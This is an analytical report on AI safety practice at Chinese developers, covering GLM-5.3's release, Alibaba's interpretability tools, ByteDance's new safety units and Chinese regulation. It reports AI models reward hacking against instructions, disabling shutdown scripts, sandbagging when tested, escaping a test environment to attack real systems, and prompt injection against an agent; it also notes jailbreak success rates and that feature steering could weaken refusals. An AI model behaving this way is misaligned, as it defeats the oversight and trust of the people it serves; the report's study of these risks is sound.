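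These comparisons favour the American companies in one respect, because CAISI tested their models through commercial services that included the developers' filters but ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The results are a fair guide to what an attacker can do with a downloaded copy, but Z.ai's own service may have filters that CAISI didn't test.

### Did GLM-5.3's safeguards improve after the delay?

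Chinese companies probably don't restrict or delay their most dangerous models much. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter limits on Chinese AI, so its findings need independent support. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, provided some. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular gave the released model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model.

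Closed American models are still much stronger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Irregular also checked whether GLM-5.3 followed instructions. In one test, researchers asked the model to find flaws they had planted in open-source programs and told it not to reproduce code it remembered from training. It repeatedly reproduced such code anyway and used it to reach the right answer. Irregular regarded this as reward hacking and warned organisations to test how well the model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom. Z.ai had studied reward hacking during training and tried to prevent it, evidently without complete success.

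Two government bodies have focused on the model's capabilities. In an assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in its own evaluation, published on 30 October, that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). That finding agrees with Z.ai's own figures, so the company described the danger accurately, even though its remedy was weak.

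Concordia AI monitors both American and Chinese developers, and its findings suggest that the problem is wider than one model. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true if models are becoming dangerous faster than developers improve their safeguards. A change in method might also account for part of the rise, because Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform in July.

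### How much does a two-week delay matter?

A restricted release gives defenders time, but only until someone else publishes a similar model without restrictions. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and at the end of August Z.ai published the weights of a model that was nearly as good at writing exploits. The defenders in Project Glasswing had a head start of less than five months, including the two weeks added by Z.ai's delay.

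That head start depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and estimates vary. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On any of these estimates, two weeks adds little. A Chinese developer that waited three months would give defenders much more time, but a rival could release its own model first.

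Some experts think the alarm about GLM-5.3 is exaggerated. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects noted on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is some evidence, but attackers rarely reveal which model they used, and investigators often need months to trace an attack. Amateurs would also have trouble running GLM-5.3, because it requires at least 217 GB, according to KIberblick, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. A criminal group could rent the necessary machines.

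Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in one month, and versions without safeguards were circulating by the end of September. Most of the model's users are presumably writing ordinary software.

Strict safeguards can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use American models in its investigation, but they refused because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. This supports Z.ai's case for giving small security teams open tools. American companies can reduce the problem by approving more defenders for their restricted models in advance, but a company that needs help during an attack may not have time to apply.

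## Have Chinese companies taken up interpretability research and built safety teams?

Alibaba has taken up interpretability research, and ByteDance has started a department for safety and alignment. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released a large set of tools for studying how its models work internally, using methods that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped develop. ByteDance announced its department only in October, so it has produced little so far. The other Chinese developers have disclosed much less. Z.ai reports at least ten technical safety staff, who protect its current products, and there seem to be no public counts of safety staff at DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Tencent.

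### How much safety research comes from companies?

Much of China's AI safety research comes from universities and state-backed institutes. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, discusses this research in *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 episode about a two-week visit. He cites Concordia AI's database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, which shows growth from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. He guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. He thinks Chinese universities do much of the work that independent nonprofits do in America, where a single donor can support an unpopular idea for years.

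The companies' share looks small. The Future of Life Institute counted technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks, including interpretability research, up to the end of May 2026:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to May | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
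| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

xAI and Mistral also have zeros.

A company with a count of zero may still have published relevant work. The institute started from another researcher's list, and its staff added the Chinese companies later, so they may have missed some papers. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking appeared after the cutoff. Still, missed papers are unlikely to explain the gap between Alibaba's 4 and Anthropic's 46.

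The Index doesn't cover ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent or Ant Group, so they have no comparable figures. ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, lists interpretability among the subjects its language-model team studies, alongside training, reasoning and memory. This shows an interest in interpretability, but not how much the team works on it.

### Alibaba's tools for looking inside Qwen

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. In Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's smaller models, the list has 4,096 numbers. A researcher learns very little from reading them one by one, because the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

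A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call the patterns features. In symbols:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here h is the original list, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. For Qwen3-8B the dictionary has about 64,000 features, but the autoencoder can use only 50 or 100 of them at a time, depending on the version. This limit makes the autoencoder "sparse" and tends to produce features that each stand for something specific. Researchers can then work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most.

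*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, presents 14 sets of these autoencoders for seven Qwen models, with a separate autoencoder for every layer. The largest model has 35 billion parameters, and Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen 3.5 Max, isn't included.

The researchers first used the tools to diagnose odd behavior. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, they ranked its features by activity and found a very active one for Chinese text. They then adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote:

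h′ = h + αd

In this formula, d is the feature's pattern and α sets how much to strengthen the feature. A negative α weakens it. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers kept its output in English by weakening the Chinese feature, and got it to continue a modern story in a classical style by strengthening a feature for classical Chinese.

The experiment on toxic language is closer to safety work. The researchers took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and set 1,000 aside for testing. They compared how often toxic and clean texts activated each feature and kept the few features with the largest difference. Their detector flags a text if any of those features activates anywhere in it.

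The detector's F1 score on English text was above 0.90. F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The features found in English also worked well on Russian and French, but much less well on Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. A company that relied on English features would therefore miss more toxic text in Chinese, the language of Alibaba's home market, although it could look for Chinese features separately.

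The Qwen team also tried to find gaps in safety training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests with examples sorted into broad categories, and rare kinds of harm may get no examples. The researchers run existing safety examples through the model and list the safety-related features that none of them activates. They then generate new examples from descriptions of those features and keep only the examples that activate the missing features. This could help a developer cover dangers that its staff forgot to list, provided the model already has features that represent them.

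Much of the remaining work aims to improve quality and reduce costs. The team used features during training to stop models from mixing languages or repeating themselves endlessly. It also found that MATH, a set of mathematics problems, activated 63 percent of the features activated by GSM8K, an easier set, so a developer that tests on MATH can probably skip GSM8K.

A second Alibaba group released similar tools a month later for three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). The group used versions that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, which are closer to what the public uses than the "base" versions behind most of *Qwen-Scope*. For the two smaller models, the group also built autoencoders for the separate parts of each layer, which can help researchers trace where a feature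 comes from.

Neither group set out to test whether a Qwen model deceives people or hides its aims. American companies hope to use interpretability for that eventually. In 2025 Amodei set a goal of having tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". Outsiders could use Alibaba's tools to look for such problems, since it has published both the autoencoders and the models' weights. But others could use the tools to weaken a model's refusals, much as the Qwen team suppressed Chinese text.

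### Where did the methods come from?

The Qwen team's use of American research is unusually well documented. The team took an additional training term, with a weight of 1/32, from a 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. This term keeps features in the dictionary from going unused. The team also cited a 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic as one of the works that made sparse autoencoders promising.

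The Qwen researchers based their method for finding gaps in safety training on a research finding as well as a tool. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a model already has a concept of harmful content before it learns to refuse, and that later training links this concept to refusing. The Qwen researchers cited this work and reasoned that they should look for harmful concepts that training hadn't yet linked to a refusal. Amodei had hoped DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's methods, and in this case a different Chinese company built on Anthropic's results.

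The release also resembles Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which provided sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma models in 2024. The Qwen team cited that work too. Alibaba's version came nearly two years after Gemma Scope and about two and a half years after the Anthropic paper.

The citations show that Alibaba's researchers read and used American work, but not that Anthropic's contribution was essential. Researchers outside the large companies, led by Hoagy Cunningham, published a similar method within weeks of Anthropic in 2023, and the Qwen team cites them as well. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai released sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama model in 2024, so Alibaba could also have learned the technique from researchers in China.

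Citations also don't show why a company chose to do the research. The Qwen researchers mentioned concerns about the reliability and trustworthiness of models that nobody understands, but they mainly argued that interpretability should become a practical way to control, audit and improve models. He et al. explained their release by noting that sparse autoencoders are expensive to train and few are publicly available. Neither team mentioned pressure to match a competitor.

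Alibaba's work is good evidence that American safety methods can spread through free copying, but weak evidence of a race to the top. Alibaba has adopted interpretability without publishing a safety framework, as one would expect if companies mostly copy what is useful to them. However, this is only one company. DeepSeek and Z.ai have free access to the same papers, but the Future of Life Institute counted no comparable release from either.

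Chinese academics also borrow openly, often from organisations that study or test AI models but don't sell them. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where researchers' slides listed METR, Redwood Research, Palisade Research, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as earlier work and inspiration. Some of the American influence on Chinese safety research would probably exist even if Anthropic had never talked about a race to the top.

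Similar work can also arise independently. At an event around the Shanghai AI conference, Labenz saw a proposal to confine a model's dangerous skills to particular components that a developer could switch off. The proposal closely resembled a method that the American company AE Studio and Anthropic published the same month, but Labenz thinks the two groups came up with the idea separately.

Labenz reports that at least one large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American writing on AI safety and summarizes it daily. The rules of his visit barred him from naming the company, so readers can't check whether the summaries have changed what it does. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, though Labenz says he paid for the trip himself.

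### ByteDance's two new departments

ByteDance formed two departments with similar-sounding roles in 2026. The first, AI Data and Safety, became public in August and is mainly a data department. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reports that it grew out of a global data team and ranks alongside Seed and Douyin in the company's structure. Its head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming.

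The department's main job is to supply data for all of ByteDance's models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门，王赢磊任负责人* (2026). Its staff set data standards, buy or generate data, clean it and check its quality. Clean data can make a model safer, but none of these reported tasks involves testing whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control.

ByteDance had a commercial reason to bring its data teams together. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed staff in late July that the company would not use distillation to develop its large models. Without training on rivals' outputs, ByteDance needs more good data of its own. At the start of 2026 it was already reportedly spending more than $10 million on data for coding models and for models that simulate the physical world.

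The October department, which Seed calls Alignment & Preparedness, is much more like a safety team at an American AI company. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui, and its first staff come from Seed's Responsible AI team and partly from its Chat team, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The department will write rules for how models should behave, test their safety and train them to stay within the limits people set. It will also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

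ByteDance plans to hire ten researchers for an AI safety team in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the planned research includes tools to monitor and explain model behavior, which could involve interpretability. ByteDance also promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams.

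ByteDance's recruitment notice for its new AGI safety department includes some specific plans, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026). It calls for safety training at every stage of a model's development, from the first training on large amounts of text to later reinforcement learning. Models would automatically attack and defend against one another so that researchers could find weaknesses. The department would also develop ways to detect and block unanticipated dangers and trace their causes.

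The Shanghai news outlet The Paper called ByteDance's Seed the first leading Chinese AI lab to set up a separate safety and alignment department. Yang (2026) explains in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* that Chinese labs had mostly left such work to company-wide compliance systems. The change matters because a compliance office usually checks whether a product follows existing rules, and few rules cover the dangers of future models. A team inside Seed can work on a model while its developers are still training it.

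It is less clear whether ByteDance copied an American company. OpenAI has used the name "Preparedness" since 2023, and Meta also has a preparedness team. The list of weapons risks is the standard one in American safety frameworks. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* adds that the department intends to work more openly with outside evaluators, a common practice at the leading American companies. These details suggest that ByteDance had American safety teams in mind.

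ByteDance said it created the department because safety and alignment now determine whether companies can deploy models on a large scale. Customers won't give an agent access to their email or bank account if they expect it to exceed its instructions. Yang links the decision to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits and carried out cyberattacks. The department appeared only a few months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that failure may have influenced ByteDance as much as the example American labs set on safety.

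The hiring plan offers some support for Amodei's account of how recruits put pressure on companies. ByteDance is advertising for alignment researchers in San Jose, near Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it may need to offer them a serious research programme and plenty of computing power. Its promise of computing power looks like an attempt to do so. But nobody has reported that a candidate turned ByteDance down over safety, or that the company created the department to attract alignment researchers.

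The promise will also be hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI made a more precise promise in 2023, to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new alignment team, and it disbanded that team less than a year later. Published tests of ByteDance's next model, or a release that the department delayed, would be better evidence.

### Safety staff at the other companies

Z.ai gave the most useful headcount, telling the Future of Life Institute in a survey response that its "Safety Center" had "10+" full-time technical staff. The institute had asked companies to distinguish between protecting current products and longer-term research, such as interpretability. Z.ai listed only product work, including preventing jailbreaks, building safety classifiers and controlling its online service.

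OpenAI's answer included teams for interpretability, dangerous-capability testing and scheming. Anthropic listed teams for interpretability, alignment and dangerous-capability testing. Both described their teams' work differently from Z.ai, but neither gave staff numbers, so the survey can't show how much larger their teams are than Z.ai's.

Even so, Z.ai reported some precautions against its own models going wrong. It said it has formal rules for using advanced models internally, which cover scheming, automated AI research and cyber offence but are less strict than its rules for public releases. It keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world. Z.ai presumably has staff working on these problems, but it didn't say how many or whether they belong to the Safety Center.

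Z.ai also agreed that developers should be careful about training a model in ways that teach it to hide its reasoning. The idea is important in American alignment research because people can monitor a model's written reasoning only if it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI endorsed the principle in identical words, which suggests that both companies chose from the survey's list. Z.ai's answer is evidence that it accepts the idea but doesn't show that it has done research on it.

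Alibaba didn't answer the survey, but the institute found that the company divides safety work between the Qwen team, which deals with the models, and a corporate security team. Alibaba's firewall detected misbehavior by its ROME agent, but the people who run a firewall may not know why a model misbehaves.

Alibaba has also published a report on its alignment measures, attack testing and content-screening tools, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Many of the people whom Chinese companies call safety staff may screen content, so a large safety staff might include few researchers who study deception or biological weapons. Alibaba doesn't appear to have said how many people it has in either group.

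DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent may employ safety researchers without advertising it. But Chinese companies seem to do less than American ones to train new safety researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide mentors for a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety, and Anthropic also runs its own paid fellowship. The Future of Life Institute found no formal mentoring programme or dedicated research grants at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

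These companies help outside researchers mainly by publishing their models' weights, since interpretability work requires access to a model's internal state. DeepSeek also releases copies of its models saved partway through training, which let researchers study how a behavior develops. Universities may end up training more of the new researchers. The Tsinghua hub plans to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing, which would give Chinese companies more specialists to recruit.

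## Is it American example or regulation that moves Chinese companies?

Regulation explains most of what Chinese AI companies routinely do about safety. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. But the CAC mainly checks for political content, so its review can't explain why Z.ai delayed a model that had become too good at hacking, or why ByteDance is hiring researchers to work on weapons risks. Partly because of ideas from abroad, Chinese officials have begun to address such dangers, but mostly through guidance that doesn't bind companies.

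### What a company has to do before launch

The CAC's requirement applies to generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes what a company has to do:

1. Write a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, which explains where the training data came from and how the company keeps the service secure.
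2. Draw up a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 categories of risk, such as political sensitivity, violence and discrimination.
3. Test the model on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The model has to refuse the right ones and answer the rest acceptably, without also refusing ordinary requests.
4. Submit the materials and wait two to five months for the review. A company that fails may have to start again, which can stretch the whole process to a year.
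5. Launch the service after approval. The CAC periodically publishes a list of what it has approved.

By March 2026 there had been more than 6,000 filings. Alibaba had 67 products and algorithms on the list and DeepSeek had three, though DeepSeek had released more models than that. A company apparently doesn't repeat the full process for every new version, so a model could gain a dangerous ability after its developer had passed the review.

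A student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba, and vendors on the shopping site Taobao offer to handle the paperwork for roughly $2,000 to $11,000. Many local governments give subsidies or cheap computing power only to companies that have filed, so companies have both legal and financial reasons to comply.

The review is strict about politics. A model mustn't call Taiwan an independent country, for example, or explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. But the CAC's rules and enforcement rarely focus on weapons or models that act against their developers' intentions. ChinaTalk adds that the top Chinese companies have done badly on tests for those dangers, and that regulators have done little in response.

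China issued the final version of its generative AI rules in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the filing system wasn't a response to Anthropic. A Chinese company would have had to build filters and test its chatbot's answers even if no American company had written a safety framework.

The system has also created a market for safety services, some of which go beyond what the CAC asks for. The Chinese company RealAI sells attack testing and monitoring, and also works on interpretability and loss of control. Zhipu, now Z.ai, has said it uses the internet company NetEase to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. But in 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing. The two statements seem to conflict, unless they concern different models.

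### How official attention moved toward severe risks

The CAC has not rushed to add more binding rules since 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260, the national standards committee, which updates its AI Safety Governance Framework every year.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, went much further into catastrophic risks than the first version, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Its drafters warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and they advised developers to keep sensitive material on those subjects out of training data. They also wanted circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations in which people might lose control of an AI system. They offered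 less advice on open models. They warned that criminals could turn such models into malicious ones, but they mainly proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific about models that misbehave without an attacker. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that hid what they had done or deliberately did badly when they noticed they were being tested. It also warns that outsiders can't easily check the safeguards on closed models, and that users can remove the safeguards on open ones and the developer can't fix every copy. But it still calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

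Companies don't have to follow either version. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising AI products. Chinese guidance can also become binding fairly quickly. TC260 published a plan to turn version 1.0 into technical standards four months after releasing it, and some of the standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. But labelling has little to do with catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security also focused on current harms.

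State testing has shifted in the same direction as the guidance. On 10 February 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, released version 2.0 of its AI safety benchmark. The new version added tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, along with tests of agents and of AI in industries such as energy. However, Concordia AI reports that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of this list, and that it's unclear when CAICT will run the rest. The first results of the year covered agents that run on people's own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks.

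In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American AI safety nonprofit. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically, but she isn't sure he meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgment.

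Soon afterwards, by 10 September, the regulator itself, the CAC, had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, according to Concordia AI.

Not everyone in the Chinese system treats these risks as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people could lose control of very advanced AI but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely soon. TC260's April 2026 list of priorities for new standards included agents, safety guardrails and the protection of personal data. It didn't name weapons or loss of control, although standards for agents might partly cover loss of control.

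Chinese agencies have moved much faster when a risky product was already in wide use. OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team described how hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent leak data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 drafted instructions for installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely. None of these agencies needed an American company to set an example, because Chinese users were already exposed.

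### Would a binding rule achieve more than a promise?

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the ratings of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It added that relying entirely on government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the risks of highly advanced AI.

This is a fair description of the companies, but a company that obeys a good law may be safer than one that makes a good promise and later changes it. The institute's own findings support this, since it reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. It also says that these four and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. American companies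 seem to respond to regulation too, so rivals' example may explain less of their behavior than Anthropic suggests.

China's own record also suggests that regulation moves companies more than voluntary promises do. None of the three Chinese companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework appears to have done so, while the CAC has processed thousands of filings. Filing may well take more work than writing a short framework, but a company can't legally launch without it, and the companies that broke the Seoul promise lost very little.

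The main counterexample is Mistral. The European Union has regulated AI more than most governments have, yet its leading AI company came last in the index. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and the European Commission was not due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models until that August. Mistral's grade shows that a law may achieve little before anyone enforces it.

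China could probably extend its existing system to severe risks more easily than build a new one. The CAC already makes companies test their models and submit the results, so it could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks. In comments published by DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. For agents, ChinaTalk expects the CAC to make companies liable for harm and leave them to solve the technical problems, as it did with content on social platforms. That liability would give companies a reason to look for dangers that officials hadn't listed.

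Under such a rule, companies might test only for what the CAC asked about, and outsiders might never see the results. The filing also concerns services offered to the public in China, but foreigners can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. To limit that risk, regulators would have to decide which weights a company may publish.

So far, regulation best explains the companies' filters, question banks and joint pledges. It explains Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 less well, because no regulator is known to have ordered it and Z.ai's plan resembled Anthropic's. Z.ai may have been trying to get ahead of a rule it expected, the same motive Amodei sees in American companies. In China, though, the rule would come from Beijing, where officials don't need Anthropic's example to know that such a rule is possible.

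### Did foreign ideas reach Chinese officials first?

American influence could also take a longer route, in which Chinese scientists pick up an idea abroad and bring it into official bodies, and it eventually reaches companies as a standard or a test. The first part of this route is well documented.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how China got its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In May 2023, Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. That November, China attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. When the American researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject of such institutes at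 a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically and said that China might have one too. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role.

The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. Its founders openly acknowledged the foreign precedent, calling it "China's version of an AI Safety Institute", and a document presented at the launch noted that various countries had already set up AI safety research organisations.

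Unlike the British and American institutes, which test models, the association had no apparent role in testing Chinese companies' models when Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025. Two of its members, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, run their own tests. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

Some of the same institutions now help write national standards. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory heads TC260's working group on AI safety and, at its first meeting, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Zhou also serves on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) with Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading American AI companies, including founding member Anthropic, share safety work. Zhou therefore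 has a fairly direct connection to the companies whose example is in question.

Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework appears to use evidence from American AI companies. It attributes its examples of misbehaving models to unnamed "industry reports." One example, a model that broke out of a test environment to improve its score and then attacked real systems, matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The others fit reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, cited by Singer and colleagues, about models that deceived people or got around oversight. If Chinese officials learned of these problems from American companies' disclosures, those disclosures may have influenced China more than the companies' published safety policies did.

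Specialists have also started to connect the two countries' rules. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses a definition of catastrophe that fits both the most serious category in China's natural disaster plan and "catastrophic risk" in California's law on frontier AI. It notes that the TC260 framework covers both the misuse of AI to make weapons and AI that escapes control. This makes the rules easier to compare, but it doesn't mean TC260 took its categories from California.

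China had its own reasons to worry about these subjects. In 2021, two years before Anthropic's first policy, China's science ministry wrote in a document that AI must always stay under human control. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the government's growing interest largely to the technology itself, and partly to Chinese groups that raised the issue with leaders who listened. It adds that the government is still undecided. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group similarly says that officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as distant while Chinese models were far behind, but have to take them more seriously now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. She adds that doing so also helps China present itself as a global leader.

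The last part of the route, from standards bodies to companies, is the least developed. Companies can ignore the framework, and CAICT hasn't scheduled all of its new tests. Companies may also influence the standards bodies, because they help write the guidance. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) states that companies took part in drafting version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance. Their staff must at least have come across the warnings about weapons and loss of control, but they could also have argued against strict requirements.

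American and British ideas have therefore reached Chinese experts and officials, but mostly through scientists, nonprofits and governments, not through competition between companies.

### Can foreign law reach Chinese developers?

Amodei's point that no law binds both American and Chinese companies is not quite true for those that sell abroad. Three laws could in principle apply the same rules to Anthropic and to a Chinese developer:

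| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties for the most advanced models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report critical incidents |
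| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, also with a $500 million revenue threshold | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

None of the three laws exempts a company for being Chinese. The EU law is the broadest. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it exempts open-weight models from some duties only if they aren't classed as posing systemic risk.

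These thresholds let some capable Chinese models through. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each word fragment and D is the number of fragments in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for V3, the model on which it built R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. V3 dates from 2024, and newer models are likely to have used more. But American chip controls push Chinese developers to get good results from less computation, and laws that measure models by computation are more likely to miss the developers that succeed.

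California's main duties also depend on a company's revenue. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent earn far more than the threshold of $500 million a year, so whether the duties apply to them depends on how much computation their models used. Some of the start-ups may earn too little to be covered, however dangerous their models are.

There are few signs so far that Chinese developers are complying with the EU's requirements. Developers can show that they meet them by signing a code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, those who sign its safety chapter agree to base decisions about releasing a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, to report on those risks to the EU's AI Office and to keep their records for at least ten years. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral but no Chinese developer. Signing is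 optional, and a company can comply in other ways.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had no public safety framework in June 2026, five months after California's SB 53 took effect. Alibaba meets the size threshold for the law's main duties, so either its models were below the computing threshold, it thought the law didn't apply to it, or it wasn't complying.

Some Chinese companies have tried to stay outside European law. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal information. According to the authority, DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from 2024, excludes users in the European Union. If companies respond to the AI Act in the same way, the Act will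 keep some Chinese models out of Europe without making them any safer.

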